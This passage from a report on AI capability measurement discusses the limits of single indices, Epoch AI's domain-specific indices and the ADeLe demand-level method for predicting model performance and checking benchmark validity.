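The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative to single indices, objects that the results depend on the models and benchmarks in the sample. If every model of a generation has a skill, or every model lacks it, the skill causes no differences in scores and factor analysis can't find it. The VisFactor subtests on incomplete pictures and words, on which no model scored above 25%, come close to the case where every model lacks a skill. A dangerous ability shared by all the leading models would leave no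 residual in any of them, even though a risk assessor would want to know about it.

### Alternatives to a single index

The easiest alternative is to keep the index and publish each model's residuals with intervals. The earlier sections suggest an uncertainty of about 4 index points, or about three months of general progress, for a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and the typical 10-point scatter. Averaging four benchmarks from one domain would reduce this to about 2 points if their errors are unrelated, so a domain lag of 5 index points would stand out. Low-resource languages would need new data first, because the index includes no multilingual exams.

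Epoch AI publishes separate domain indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from the domain's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs on mathematics like a model with a general index of 160. To receive such an index, a model needs scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. To calculate intervals, Epoch AI resamples each model's results 10 times for each of about 1,000 versions of the general fit.

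Because Epoch AI scales every domain to the general index's pace, its domain scores can't be used to compare long-term trends. They can still help people choose between current models and can reveal a sudden jump, as with Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index needed 34 extra benchmarks, and a chemistry or visual index would need similar work.

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) builds a model's ability profile by first rating each question on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning, comprehension and several kinds of knowledge. Each rating follows an expert-written rubric and measures how much of that ability the question demands. Comparing the ratings with the model's right and wrong answers shows the level of demand it can handle on each scale. Rating a question the model has never seen on the same scales then makes it possible to predict whether the model will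 answer it correctly.

The ADeLe Team tested these predictions on 15 models using AUROC, the chance that the method rates a question the model answers correctly as easier for it than one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. The average was about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from new tasks. The small drop suggests that the scales capture something that carries over between tasks, which a risk assessor needs when no benchmark for the task exists.

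The ratings also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers claim. ChemLLMBench, a set of chemistry tasks, scored only 25% on this check, and a test of medical calculations scored 0%, because the abilities needed to answer the questions had little or no overlap with those the designers named. A residual on such a benchmark would be a poor measure of a model's ability in chemistry or medicine, even if it were perfectly repeatable.

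The strongest models in the ADeLe results are OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, so the accuracy figures may not hold for the agents of late 2026. ADeLe uses a single scale for knowledge of the natural sciences, so a model strong in biology and weak in chemistry would get one average level. No scale covers the language a question is written in. The first version was designed for text, although the ADeLe Team expects to extend it to models that handle images.
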